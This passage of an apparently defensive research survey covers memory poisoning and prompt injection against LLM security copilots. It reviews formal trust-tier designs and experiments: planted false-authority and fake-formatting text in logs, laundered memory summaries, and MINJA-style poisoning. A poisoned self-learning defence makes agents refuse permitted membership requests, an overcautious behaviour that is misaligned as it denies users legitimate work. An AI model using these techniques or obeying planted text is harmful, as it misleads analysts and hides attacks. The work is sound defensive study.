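T1 has the most direct consequence for design. It counts against Ouyang and Hou's selective labelling. Louck argues that an attacker can suppress the influence estimates, after which the system defaults to "trusted". Hu and colleagues' rule isn't vulnerable to this attack because it gives every model-written note the lowest authority, regardless of its content.

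T2 shows only that this design fails without write-time labels, which is a narrower result than the word "necessity" suggests. Louck limits the claim to the model. The result doesn't rule out a design that protects the store in another way, such as never letting the agent read untrusted text.

T3 is partly true by construction because the gate's test for allowing an action is the same as the security condition, as Louck notes in the proof. So the theorem can't show that two supporting principals are enough to make a claim reliable. It does show that an attacker can't get around the test by paraphrasing an item, repeating it or waiting for a later session, which is the part a designer could easily get wrong. In Louck's benchmark on eight language models, no attack on this design succeeded.

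### One analyst or two principals

The default value of k is 2, and Louck counts principals as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data. Two endpoints run by the same vendor would not qualify. The aim is to limit the damage if an attacker takes over one trusted source, and Louck relates it to Clark and Wilson's separation of duties.

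The promotion step in the backup example doesn't meet this standard. One analyst approves a note, and the copilot can then cite it for as long as it remains in force. That approval comes from one principal instead of the required two, and it isn't a fresh user authorisation, which Louck defines as a single-use token tied to one tool, one value and one moment. T3 at the default setting therefore doesn't cover an ordinary tiered store with one reviewer per note. The SOC could bring the store within the theorem by requiring agreement between the administrator's list and a separately run change-approval system, as long as neither copies its data from the other. Many routine facts about an organisation's machines probably have only one authoritative source, so the software would have to ask a person each time it used one of them.

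A reviewer can also bypass the requirement by restating a claim, because the model gives full authority to anything that arrives through the user's own channel. If the second reviewer had typed "The nightly transfer is an approved backup" as a new entry instead of clicking approve, the model would have labelled it trusted at once, even though the claim still came from the attacker and the reviewer still hadn't checked it. A label can't show whether an analyst who restates a claim has checked it.

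### Limits of the model

TLC checked a very small model, with three memory slots, at most two sessions, and k set to 2, which gives 3,270 reachable states for T3. An exhaustive search of this model would miss an attack that needed four stored items.

Louck extends the result with an inductive argument. TLC started from every state that satisfies the security condition and some basic consistency conditions, including states that normal operation never produces, and confirmed that no single step leads to a violation. Louck then argued by hand that this holds for any number of slots and sessions. Paraphrasing, for example, changes only the text and the derivation record, and the gate reads neither. The argument is simple enough to be fairly convincing, but no program has checked it for stores of arbitrary size, which Louck leaves to future work.

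The assumption about labels matters more in practice. Louck's guarantees all assume that the software identifies each channel correctly and derives the origin from it. Log lines fit this assumption badly because a single line, sent through one authenticated channel, can contain text from both the logging program and an attacker. Labeling the line trusted would let the attacker's text through, while labeling it untrusted would also downgrade the program's accurate record of when the job ran.

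The software also has to know which stored item an action relied on. Louck's gate reads the sensitive value, such as a payee, from the structured request. But an agent could assemble a value from several untrusted fragments while reasoning, and Louck concedes that the gate may not trace such a value. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) define one function that identifies where each input came from and another that identifies which input's instructions led to an action. They compare both to the idealised components that cryptographers use in proofs, and say that perfect versions may not exist. An input's origin is often available from the software that delivered it, but its influence on the action is harder to establish because it has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network.

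Finally, the guarantee covers only the agent's actions, not its answers. An untrusted note may still influence what the agent tells a person, provided the software shows where the note came from. The guarantee therefore excludes much of what copilots do in a SOC, including advising an analyst who then closes the theft alert. If the copilot closed the alert itself, the guarantee would apply only if the SOC had set up its action gate to cover closures, as described earlier.

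### Hiding untrusted text from the agent

*PerMIT*, published in October 2026, addresses biased answers by controlling what the agent can read. It divides the work between two language models. The protected agent makes plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined reader searches and summarises the untrusted store but has no tools, so planted instructions cannot make it call any.

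When the protected agent asks for information, it receives an opaque handle, a reference that reveals nothing about the content. It gets the same handle whether or not the reader found anything, so it can't tell whether a match exists. To use the content, the agent must submit the handle to a confirmation gate. The gate shows the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction to a verifier, which can be a person or a model. If the verifier accepts, the software makes a trusted copy valid only for the tool named in the request. The verifier can also release the text for the agent to read without letting any sensitive tool use it.

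In the backup case, the log lines would enter the store as untrusted, as all tool outputs do. The copilot could ask the reader for a summary, but the summary would also be untrusted, and the copilot would receive only a handle. Five weeks later, while working on the theft alert, it might search for earlier information about the transfer and receive another handle. It could not close the alert based on that information until the gate had shown somebody the sentence and its source in the file-server log. The attacker's wording could not have influenced the copilot's plan before then.

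Under Action Integrity, one of the two main theorems, the user must have either typed each detail that reaches a sensitive tool or approved it in exactly that form for exactly that tool. Pasted text doesn't count as typed and enters the store as untrusted.

Reasoning Integrity compares two runs of the system, ρ₁ and ρ₂. They have the same starting conditions, typed inputs, schedule and random choices, but their untrusted content may differ in any way. DT is the complete record of what the system displayed for review and what the reviewer decided, and Beh is the protected agent's observable behaviour. Then:

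DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

Suppose the attacker's description reads "approved backup" in one run and "monthly test" in the other. If the gate showed the same things and received the same decisions in both runs, the copilot must have behaved identically. An attacker can therefore influence the agent only by changing what the gate shows or how someone responds to it. This guarantee is stronger than Louck's because it covers the agent's replies as well as its actions, until someone releases the text.

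Both theorems assume that labels reflect the true source, that stored text never changes and that the display is accurate. Action Integrity also assumes that acceptance is sound, meaning that the person intends that value for that tool. *PerMIT* states that a verifying model can violate this assumption, and that it uses "trust" to mean authorisation, not factual correctness. The second reviewer did intend to approve the backup note, so he would satisfy the assumption and the theorem would hold even though the theft would go unnoticed.

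The proofs give stronger assurance than a search of a small model. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the core for a single user over runs of any length. It only partly covers batch approval, and the rules for sharing approved entries between users have only written proofs. No theorem shows that a company's actual software matches the model.

### What an approval covers

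An approval in *PerMIT* applies to a text and a tool but not to a task, a purpose or a period. If an analyst accepted the backup sentence as a reason to close one harmless alert, the copilot could later use the same sentence and tool to close the theft alert without asking again. Louck's single-use authorisation would prevent this, but analysts would have to answer the same question every time a genuine backup set off an alert. As a compromise, a SOC could give approvals a scope and an expiry date, as in the record described earlier. *PerMIT* mentions such limits as a possible extension, but its proofs do not cover them.

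The design also suits a personal assistant better than a triage agent. An assistant may need one phone number from an untrusted page, and its owner can confirm the number at a glance. A triage agent reads tool output, uses it to choose the next query, and then reads the answer. Since all tool output is untrusted, a protected agent would need approval before almost any log line could influence its next step. The reader could analyse the logs for the agent, but the agent could not see the conclusion without approval.

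*PerMIT* found some of this drawback in tests on general assistant tasks. It paired each of three agents with three different verifying models and ran 120 harmless checks per pairing. The gate received between 98 and 125 requests per pairing, or about one per check. The verifiers wrongly rejected between 8.2% and 32.2% of these requests, which is a substantial false quarantine rate.

The attack tests are weaker evidence of the verifiers' quality. They used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which planted text lies dormant in memory until a later session. When a model verified the requests, no attack succeeded against any of the four agents. But with a gate that accepted every request, all attacks still failed against two of the agents, and 10% succeeded against the other two. Most of the protection in these tests therefore came from hiding the text rather than from the verifiers' decisions.

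### Label creep

Rules that pass on the lowest level of trust share a problem: labels fall easily and rise only when someone intervenes. This is known as label creep. The MITRE report describes the effect without using the name. In its low-water mark policy, a subject may read anything, but its own level drops to that of the least trusted object it has read:

new level(subject) = min(level(subject), level(object))

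Biba called the policy's behaviour "rather disagreeable" because a program could lose the right to modify data it needed, and only a restart could restore it. A copilot that opened a runbook and then a log would drop to the log's level for the rest of the session. In another version, the objects that a subject modifies also drop to its level. Biba warned that careless use could leave every subject and object at the lowest level that anyone had accessed.

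A simple calculation shows how quickly this could happen to a SOC's notes. If a note draws on n sources, and each has an independent probability p of containing text that an attacker could influence, then:

P(note keeps a trusted label) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each source independently has a probability p = 0.5 of being untrusted, about 1.6% of notes drawn from six sources keep a trusted label. Real sources are not independent, but p is probably well above 0.5 for a team that mostly reads logs, emails and suspicious files. Under the rule from Hu and colleagues, the share is zero from the start.

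When nearly every note is untrusted, the label no longer helps a reviewer decide which ones to check first. The software can still enforce the label, but a note becomes useful outside its case only if someone endorses it. Suppose a copilot writes 200 notes a day, 197 of them are untrusted, and a proper check takes five minutes. Reviewing the untrusted notes would take more than 16 hours a day, or two full analyst shifts. The formal guarantee still holds, but it now depends almost entirely on people reviewing notes well, which the proofs assume they do.

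One response to label creep is to estimate which sources influenced a note and ignore the rest. Biba's report suggested that a detailed analysis of a program's computations could refine such labels. For a language model, though, that analysis is another judgement that planted text can affect, and T1 applies to any gate that relies on it. This approach therefore reopens the laundering channels.

Labelling the parts of a log line separately looks more promising, because it depends on the log's format and not on a model's judgement. The transfer's time, size and destination come from the program, while the description comes from whoever started the job. Software could fill in a note from the program's fields alone and give it a higher trust label than a note that uses the description. In the backup case, such a note would record a large nightly transfer to an outside address, with no claim that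 anyone had approved it. This only works for logs whose fields somebody has classified in advance, and it would not help with emails or documents, where the outsider wrote everything.

A SOC can also postpone reviewing a note until it becomes the reason for an action. If that ever happens to ten of the 197 notes, the five-minute checks take 50 minutes instead of 16 hours. Louck and *PerMIT* both put approval at the point of use. But the analyst then has to check the backup note during a possible data theft, while the copilot waits to close the alert. Saved approvals would reduce requests only when the same text comes up again. SOC notes often differ in a time, an address or a machine name, and *PerMIT*'s gate would treat each variation as new.

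Sharing approvals spreads the work further. In *PerMIT*'s proposal for groups, an entry becomes available to everyone after N people have endorsed it. If an attacker controls f of those identities, and each honest reviewer has at least a probability q of catching a false entry, the chance that it gets through without a dispute is at most:

(1 − q)^(N − f)

Let q be the chance that a reviewer catches an error that earlier reviewers missed. With N = 3 reviewers, one compromised account and q = 0.8, the chance that all three approve an erroneous entry is 4%. The full bound adds a term for disputed entries, which go to a panel of reviewers, and a larger N does not reduce that term. If analysts approve an entry because two colleagues already have, q for the third reviewer is close to zero, and the extra signatures add almost no protection.

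## Experiments on security agents that learn from attacker-controlled evidence

A formal model can show that an attacker has a route into memory, but not how often the route works. Researchers estimate this by planting text in something an agent reads, without the tiers in place, and counting how often the agent does what the attacker wanted. The two experiments closest to SOC work tested a log-reading assistant and a defence that writes its own rules. Most of the others used office assistants, shopping agents or agents that look up health records.

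### Planted text in security logs

Pandey and Bhujang gave GPT-4o mini three SOC tasks: labelling a log as benign, suspicious or malicious, summarising it, and recommending a response. Each condition used 200 synthetic logs, 120 of which recorded attacks such as password guessing or malicious database commands. In every malicious log, the researchers planted text in one field that an outsider could have filled in. The attacker succeeded if the model called the log benign, omitted or played down the attack in its summary, or advised against acting.

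The experiments tested four kinds of planted text. Direct orders to ignore previous instructions never changed a label, and text made to look encoded never worked on any task. False claims of authority, such as a remark supposedly from a SOC administrator, were much more effective. So were imitations of the formatting around a log, which made the planted verdict look like part of the system's own output.

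There were also four defence modes. One had no protection. Another put each field between tags and told the model that field values were untrusted data. The other two kept the tags and either filtered out suspicious phrases or restricted the model to a short list of permitted answers. The success rates for the two effective kinds of text were:

| Task | Planted text | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed answers |
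| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Labelling | Imitated formatting | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitated formatting | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Imitated formatting | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Sampling error is roughly ±7 to 9 percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. Averaged over all tasks and all four kinds of text, attack success fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. That average includes two kinds of text that hardly ever worked. For the two in the table, success fell from about half to just under a quarter.

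The summaries are the most relevant to memory. With imitated formatting and no defence, they almost never contained an explicit verdict of "benign", but 96% left out the attack, softened it or concluded that nothing needed doing. If a copilot saved such a summary as a note, a reviewer who read only the note would find nothing to question. However, Pandey and Bhujang measured single outputs and did not test stored memory.

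*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which crafted requests planted misleading records in monitoring data, leading agents that manage cloud infrastructure to compromise their own clusters. A filter that took account of the data's structure blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance. This gives some support for labelling the parts of a log line separately, though again the attack did not depend on memory.

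### A defence that learned too broad a rule

In SED, the self-learning defence that Noor and Jiang studied, one model judges each finished task. If it finds harm, another model writes a general rule, which the software saves without anyone reviewing it.

Noor and Jiang ran SED in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated workplace tools, including a copy of Slack. They had the agent, a small Nemotron model, read content with a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent complied, and SED's judge correctly marked the episode as harmful. The right lesson was to refuse membership changes requested in untrusted text, but SED could instead write a rule that treated all membership changes as unsafe.

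They then gave the agent five legitimate requests to add or invite people, and repeated the whole experiment ten times. In the control condition, where SED had learned from an ordinary injection attack but not from this one, the agent completed all 50 requests. After a single poisoned episode, it completed 18 (36%). The agent refused at least one legitimate request in each of the ten poisoned runs, but four unrelated tasks were unaffected. The effect was smaller in a second batch of ten runs, where the agent completed 52% of requests, but the error ranges overlap.

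The original attack succeeded in all six attempts when SED had no learned rules, but failed in all 60 attempts against the poisoned defence. An operator who tested only that attack would have concluded that SED worked perfectly.

More poisoned episodes did not broaden the rule further. During later ordinary work, the completion rate recovered to roughly 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory and requests to add several people at once still failed. Noor and Jiang found a similar pattern in published results for Membrane, another defence that learns from attacks. At a 20% poisoning rate, Membrane's attack success rate rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, but its wrongful refusal rate rose from 10.8% to 15.4%.

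The attack works only if the agent first follows the hidden instruction, because otherwise SED has nothing to learn from. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 all resisted the instruction. More direct attacks on SED also failed. In ten tests, Noor and Jiang put false claims of harm in tool output, formatted as audit logs or system notices. None of them deceived the judge, which based its decisions on what the agent had done.

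That result is encouraging for notes about an agent's own actions, because software can compare them with the record of tool calls. It is less encouraging for the backup case, because whether someone approved the nightly transfer is a fact about the company, and the log contains no independent record of it.

### Would a reviewer have caught it?

Noor and Jiang did not test human reviewers, but the case poses a problem for human promotion. The reviewer rejected the backup note after finding that its central claim was false, whereas SED's rule came from a real, correctly identified attack. A reviewer could open the evidence, confirm every detail, replay the attack and watch the rule stop it, and all of those checks would favour approval.

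The rule is faulty because it also blocks legitimate activity, which the evidence of the attack doesn't include. Suppose an intruder enters a company through a remote-support tool, and the copilot proposes a rule to isolate any machine that opens a remote-support session. The rule would have stopped the intruder, but it would also cut off every employee who calls the help desk. A reviewer might see the problem at once if they know the help desk uses that tool, but otherwise they have no particular reason to look for it.

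How a lesson is promoted therefore affects whether the reviewer catches a mistake in it. A reviewer who approves the exact text is shown a rule that looks sound. An analyst who restates the lesson from the evidence is more likely to catch the mistake, because they have to decide which part of the episode was wrong. The review form that Qi and colleagues used also requires reviewers to state where a claim applies and give counterexamples, which are the two things that matter here.

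Noor and Jiang used software to supply the counterexamples, adding a check that runs before SED saves a rule. A model writes eight legitimate requests for the same kind of action, and the check tests whether the proposed rule would reject them. It also looks for rules that name an action without restricting who asked for it. If a rule is too broad, SED rewrites it at most twice and must still detect the original attack. Of 25 proposed rules, 15 were narrow enough at first, nine were narrow enough after rewriting, and one stayed too broad.

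With this check, Nemotron completed 88% of the legitimate requests, up from 52%. A simpler remedy, giving the rule-writing model one matching harmless example, raised completion to 82%, a difference within the margin of error. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the simpler remedy raised completion from 44% to 72%, more than the check, which raised it to 60%. The original attack still failed in every condition.

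Some refusals remained even when the rule contained the right exception, because the agent applied it too cautiously. A reviewer can't see this from the rule's wording, so it would probably be most useful to show them the proposed rule along with a list of ordinary requests that the agent refused while the rule was in force.

Quarantine has a drawback here too, because while the rule waits for review, the agent remains open to an attack that succeeded six times out of six. A SOC could let a restrictive rule take effect immediately with a short expiry, because people usually notice when their legitimate requests fail. It would be a mistake to do the same for a note that relaxes a check, because nobody would notice if the copilot wrongly closed a theft alert.

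### Four ways into memory

SED writes to memory only after a harmful episode, but general agents can do so in more ways. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe four write channels in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. An agent may save something because text it reads contains an instruction to do so, or because its operator's standing instructions are to keep useful information. It may also save a summary when a conversation grows too long, or turn the steps of a finished task into a reusable procedure.

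The benchmark MPBench has 3,240 test cases covering six classes of attack. The experiments used two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. Each case first checks whether the planted content reached memory, then whether it influenced a related request in a new session. OpenClaw does not write procedures, so one class does not apply to it.

| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: influence, if written | HERMES: written | HERMES: influence, if written |
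| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A command to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| A command that waits for the user to say something like "yes" | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| A claim repeated until a summary keeps it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| A false fact with no command | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| A made-up record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| A task whose steps become a bad procedure | – | – | 58% | 62% |

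The backup note counts as a false fact. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that such a fact passes both stages, which is about 27% on HERMES and 0.5% on OpenClaw. Both agents used the same model, so this more than fiftyfold difference must come from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more readily and puts its memory into the prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw saves more selectively and retrieves memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

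So a designer can gain considerable protection from stricter saving and retrieval before adding any tiers. Some of that protection comes from the agent remembering less, though, and Dash and colleagues note that the behaviors that make HERMES easy to poison are meant to help it with long tasks. Filters don't remove this trade-off, because the best unmodified detector they tested caught 84% of attacks that left obvious traces in the text but only 43% of attacks that didn't, such as false facts.

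The figures for email, web and Slack tasks may not reflect real deployments, because the researchers placed the planted text directly in the prompt and labelled it as untrusted external data. A deployed agent would fetch the text itself, possibly without a label, and might be less careful with it.

### One insertion followed by ordinary work

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracks planted text through many later sessions, whereas MPBench covers only one. It uses 155 task sequences in banking, travel, Slack and general office work. The attacker's text appears once, in the result of a tool call, and the agent then carries on with ordinary tasks. Each session starts with a fresh context, so the text can affect later sessions only through memory. The study compared five memory systems, using GPT-5.6-Luna as the main model.

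In 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work, four of the systems stored some form of the planted text about 98% of the time. Mem0, which extracts individual facts from a session, stored it 61% of the time. The systems differed more in how often they retrieved the text. Graphiti, which returns relationships between things instead of whole passages, retrieved it in 33% of later sessions, while A-MEM, which searches session notes, retrieved it in 90%.

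Retrieval led the agent to carry out the attacker's goal less than a quarter of the time. Overall, the agent carried it out in 8% to 21% of later sessions, depending on the memory system, and at least once in 15% to 46% of sequences. When an automated process refined the wording for each memory system, the range for sequences rose to 30% to 71%.

When an agent acted on the planted text, the record of that session could also go into memory as a new entry with the same content. On A-MEM, about 40% of the sessions that retrieved the text received at least one of these new entries, sometimes alongside the original. As in Shang and colleagues' experiment with distilled skills, deleting only the original entry would leave the new ones in place.

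A fuller memory weakened the attack. Yang and colleagues loaded an average of 48 harmless past conversations before running 31 sequences that moved between kinds of work. Every system then retrieved the planted text less often, and the agent acted on it in at most 5.3% of later sessions, and never with Letta. But a low rate per session adds up over a long sequence. With Memora, which had the 5.3% rate, the agent still carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 45% of runs. A SOC copilot may handle more alerts in a day than these agents handled tasks in an entire sequence.

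### Re-testing MINJA on health records

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported some of the highest early success rates for memory poisoning. Its attack, MINJA, needs no direct access to the memory. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory all users share. Their requests lead the agent to save false reasoning, for instance that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent follows the saved example and looks up the wrong person.

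Health-record, shopping and question-answering agents saved the false reasoning in 98.2% of attempts and followed it in 76.8% of later requests. The rate at which they followed it ranged from 57% on one set of health records (MIMIC-III) to 99% on the shopping task with GPT-4o.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested whether these rates would hold if the memory already contained correct records. They tried 50 variants of the attack on a health-record agent, using one pair of patients. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When it started with six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to 6.7% with GPT-4o mini and to zero with Llama.

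With GPT-4o mini, correct entries about the same patient displaced false ones in the search results. Llama still accepted the false instructions almost every time, but then followed the correct examples. The protection weakened when the search returned ten entries instead of three, and the attack's success rate rose from 6% to 38% with GPT-4o mini and from zero to 27% with Llama.

Sunil and colleagues describe the original tests as idealised, which is only partly fair. Dong and colleagues mixed 30 to 50 harmless requests into each main experiment, and in a separate test they varied the number from 25 to 100. As the number rose, attack success fell from 69% to 31% on MIMIC-III, but only from 96% to 89% on the other health records, and it barely changed on the shopping task. However, none of the harmless requests in the main experiments concerned the victim. Two relevant entries in the re-test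 may have had more effect than dozens of unrelated ones in the original.

The comparison is imperfect because Dong and colleagues sent 10 or 15 attack requests per target, while the re-test used two in the comparison above and never more than four. Sunil and colleagues also retrieved entries by counting the character changes needed to turn one request into another, a crude measure that favours near-identical wording. Doubling the attack requests to four made little difference in their set-up, but it might matter more with an ordinary similarity search. They suggest that a hospital with millions of records would be much harder to attack, which is plausible but far beyond the six entries they tested.

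Correct entries were found to protect best when they concern the same subject as the false one. The backup case had no such entries, because the copilot had never seen the transfer before and the administrator's list left it out without saying it was unapproved. Attackers tend to introduce new machines, new accounts and unfamiliar transfers, so a large memory may offer the least protection in the cases that matter most to a SOC. A curated entry stating that the transfer is *not* approved would give the search something correct to return.

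### Trust scores that failed in both directions

Sunil and colleagues also built a defence that gives each new entry a trust score between 0 and 1 and stores only entries that score high enough. The score combines a model's assessment with checks for dangerous code and known attack phrases. It also depends on whether the agent's answer matches the dataset's correct answer, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

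They ran 101 poisoned requests against it twice. With GPT-4o mini, 23 candidate entries reached the scoring step and none scored above 0.4. The defence rejected them all, which kept poisoned entries out of the memory only by leaving it empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence accepted 82 of 151 entries, all with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of the accepted entries were poisoned.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that such thresholds need careful calibration, but no threshold would have fixed the Gemini results. Every accepted entry scored 1.0, whether it was poisoned or harmless, and every rejected entry scored 0.4 or less. A threshold strict enough to stop the 54 poisoned entries would also have stopped the 28 harmless ones. The score measured the model's confidence, which the attack had raised. Dong and colleagues found the opposite error when they asked GPT-4o to flag any request that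 might carry a risk. On MIMIC-III, it caught 123 of 135 attack requests but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones.

A store that assigns trust by origin does not need a model to make this judgement. But it would have put the poisoned and harmless entries in the same untrusted tier, because both came from ordinary users, and someone would still have had to tell them apart.

### How far this is from a working SOC

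None of these experiments used a live SOC. The tasks were simulated or drawn from research datasets, and several of the models were small or old by late 2026. Results from older models can overstate or understate the risk to newer ones. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier published findings, and it predicted that direct orders would suppress 92% of attack labels with no defence in place, but they suppressed none when tested on a real model.

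Newer models are not reliably safer, though. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted memories in assistants running GPT-5.5 in up to 99.8% of attempts. Across the models they tested, planted memories that a later search retrieved led to the attacker's intended action 60–89% of the time. Their success rate for planting memories reached 95% on Kimi-K2.6. Its successor, Kimi-K3, resisted Noor and Jiang's injections, but the attacks differed, so the two results don't show that the problem was fixed in the newer model.

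Even research specifically on SOC memory has relied on synthetic data. *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) presents a filter for proposed memories, such as a message asking a SOC agent to remember that certain traffic belongs to an approved exercise. In tests on 1,000 scenarios written by GPT-4, the filter quarantined every attack from outside because it has a rule that quarantines anything from an unverified outside source, regardless of content.

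The rule would do little about the backup note if the software treated the copilot as a verified internal source. Roy and Basu's filter gives an "operational fact" a risk score of 0.10, compared with 0.80 for a request to suppress alerts. The note reads like an operational fact, so the filter would probably accept it unless it concerned a system marked as critical.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduces ALERT-BENCH, which replays a company's recorded activity through a live SIEM and makes agents search for their own evidence. Researchers could use it to run a more realistic test by planting text in the fields that outsiders control, letting the agent save notes over several weeks of replayed alerts, and counting how many real attacks the agent later closes as false alarms.

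## Experiments on whether origin labels survive summarising

A trust tier works only if the store still records where a piece of text came from after the agent has rewritten it. Agents often rewrite text when they condense logs into notes, merge old notes, or compress conversations that no longer fit in the context.

In the backup example, the copilot's note kept the claim but left out that it came from the description field. If the software files the note under its author, the claim becomes an internal system's finding. This doesn't break the rule against outsiders writing to the notes tier, because the copilot wrote the note. But a later search presents the note as internal, a reviewer sees the copilot as its source, and an action gate that accepts the agent's own findings lets the note support a closure.

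Several studies from 2026 measured how often this happens and which repairs work. None ran in a SOC, and their tasks are mostly payments, messages and software development.

### A memory can be laundered without causing harm yet

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) split each test into two tasks. In the first, an agent reads outside material, such as a web page, and a model condenses it into a memory. In the second, the agent retrieves the memory while doing something else and may act on it. One page contains a suggestion to "resume workflow PM-A011 for future monitor setup". The stored memory describes this as the user's workflow, so a stranger's suggestion looks like the user's own habit.

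The study reports two rates over the malicious cases:

laundering rate = share of cases whose memory presents outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation

attack success rate = share of cases in which the agent takes the unauthorised action

The attack success rate and the laundering rate can differ widely. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, wrote the memories for 96 malicious cases built on AgentDojo's simulated workplace tools. The agent took the unauthorised action in 8 cases, an attack success rate of 0.083, so the memory would have seemed fairly safe by that measure alone. But the memory misstated the origin in 95 cases, a laundering rate of 0.990.

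The low attack rate also depended on which model wrote the memories. Across six models, laundering on these cases stayed between 96% and 100%, while attack success ranged from 5% to 49%. Among the four Qwen models, attack success rose with model size. An organisation that upgraded its summarising model might therefore see more attacks succeed, even though its labels failed about as often as before.

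The laundering rate is arguably the more useful of the two measures for a SOC, because a note with a false origin label can mislead an analyst even if the copilot never acts on it.

### Repairs after the summary has been written

Xu and colleagues then placed defences at different points in the process. The table gives results for 30 synthetic malicious cases and 12 harmless ones, in which the user had confirmed the action. Two models wrote the memories.

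| Defence | Attack success, Qwen2.5-3B | Attack success, Llama3-8B | Harmless actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87% | 100% | Not reported |
| Search the finished summary for signs of an outside source | 87% | 100% | Not reported |
| Filter the summary for dangerous content | 27% | 30% | 50% |
| Name the source in the summary's text, with no gate | 97% | 100% | Not reported |
| Gate actions, without reliable origin labels | 0% | 0% | 100% |
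| Keep origin labels outside the text and gate actions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Searching the finished summary for signs of its source made no difference, because the summariser had already removed them. The content filter caught more, but it blocked half of the harmless actions. It stopped none of the 30 more carefully disguised cases with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B.

A model could not work out each memory's source from its wording either. In the experiment, a strict setting blocked every legitimate action, and a permissive one let through 98% of attacks.

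Naming the source in the text did not reduce attack success, which was, if anything, slightly higher. Telling the copilot to write more careful notes may therefore not solve the problem. A more careful summary may preserve more of what the attacker wanted done, though the study did not test that explanation. In the backup case, a note saying that "approved backup" came from the description field would still help a human reviewer, though the experiment had none. It would not protect a system in which software never checks the source before acting.

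Without reliable labels, the gate failed in the opposite direction and refused even actions the user had approved. It allowed purchases, deletions and similar actions only if the user's confirmation was on record. The ordinary summaries did not keep that record, so the gate could not distinguish a purchase the user had approved from one a web page had suggested. A SOC would have the same problem if an analyst properly approved a note and a later merge dropped the record of who had approved it. The gate would then block closures the analyst had authorised, and the team would have a strong reason to switch it off.

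The version that worked stores the source, trust level, rewriting history and any confirmation in fields that the model cannot write to. As in Hu and colleagues' rule, each claim gets at most the trust of its least trusted source, and only a recorded confirmation tied to the same person, target and kind of action can raise it. Before an action, the software finds the entries that mention the action's details, such as a file or an account, and uses the least trusted match. An approval for one server therefore cannot justify an action on another, as it could with the simple gate described earlier.

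The zeros in the last row follow partly from the set-up, because a malicious case is defined as one with no recorded confirmation, and the gate requires one. The result shows that the software applied this rule and did not block confirmed actions. The experiment does not measure how often a person would confirm the wrong thing, which Xu and colleagues leave outside their threat model.

The gate also depends on the search finding the right record. With 20 irrelevant memories added and ten entries returned per search, the gate blocked 21% of legitimate actions because the search had missed the entry containing the confirmation. Returning 20 entries reduced this to 1%.

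### Five defences against three kinds of laundering

Louck's benchmark tests more recent models on the three laundering channels from the formal model: self-summary, echo through a trusted tool, and manufactured corroboration. The eight models are GPT-5 Chat and GPT-4o mini (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google), Llama 4 Maverick (Meta), Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) and DeepSeek's chat model. The scenarios come from 12 fields, including IT security, and each attack is meant to trigger an action such as a payment, a changed setting or a data transfer.

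There are five classes of defence, counting no defence as one. Content scoring trusts an entry that looks harmless or that several entries repeat. Lineage tracking refuses an entry with a recorded link to an untrusted source. Single-session flow control tracks untrusted data within a session but assumes that stored memory is clean. Origin binding is Louck's own design. Pooled over the eight models, the results were:

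| Defence | Direct attacks that succeed | Laundered attacks that succeed | Corroborated legitimate actions allowed | Uncorroborated legitimate actions allowed without asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage tracking | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Single-session flow control | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Origin binding | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

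Content scoring stopped every direct attack, but it did no better than no defence once the attacker's text had been laundered. Louck had a model score entries for malice and tried thresholds across the full range. At the strictest threshold that still allowed every legitimate action, 26% of laundered attacks got through, and only blocking everything stopped them all.

The 47% for lineage tracking averages very different results. The rule resisted manufactured corroboration because each planted item kept its own link to an untrusted source. In a follow-up with three models, 78% of self-summaries and 74% of tool echoes got past the rule. A stricter rule, which refused any entry without a conclusive trusted link, stopped the self-summaries but still let through 74% of the echoes and blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear.

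When origin binding was tested without its origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as they did against an undefended agent. Without elevation, the rule that lets independent trusted sources raise an entry's authority, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. Promotion plays the same role in a tiered store, so the 19-point drop is a rough guide to what a store would lose by quarantining notes and never promoting any. The actual loss would depend on how much of a team's work relies on outside information.

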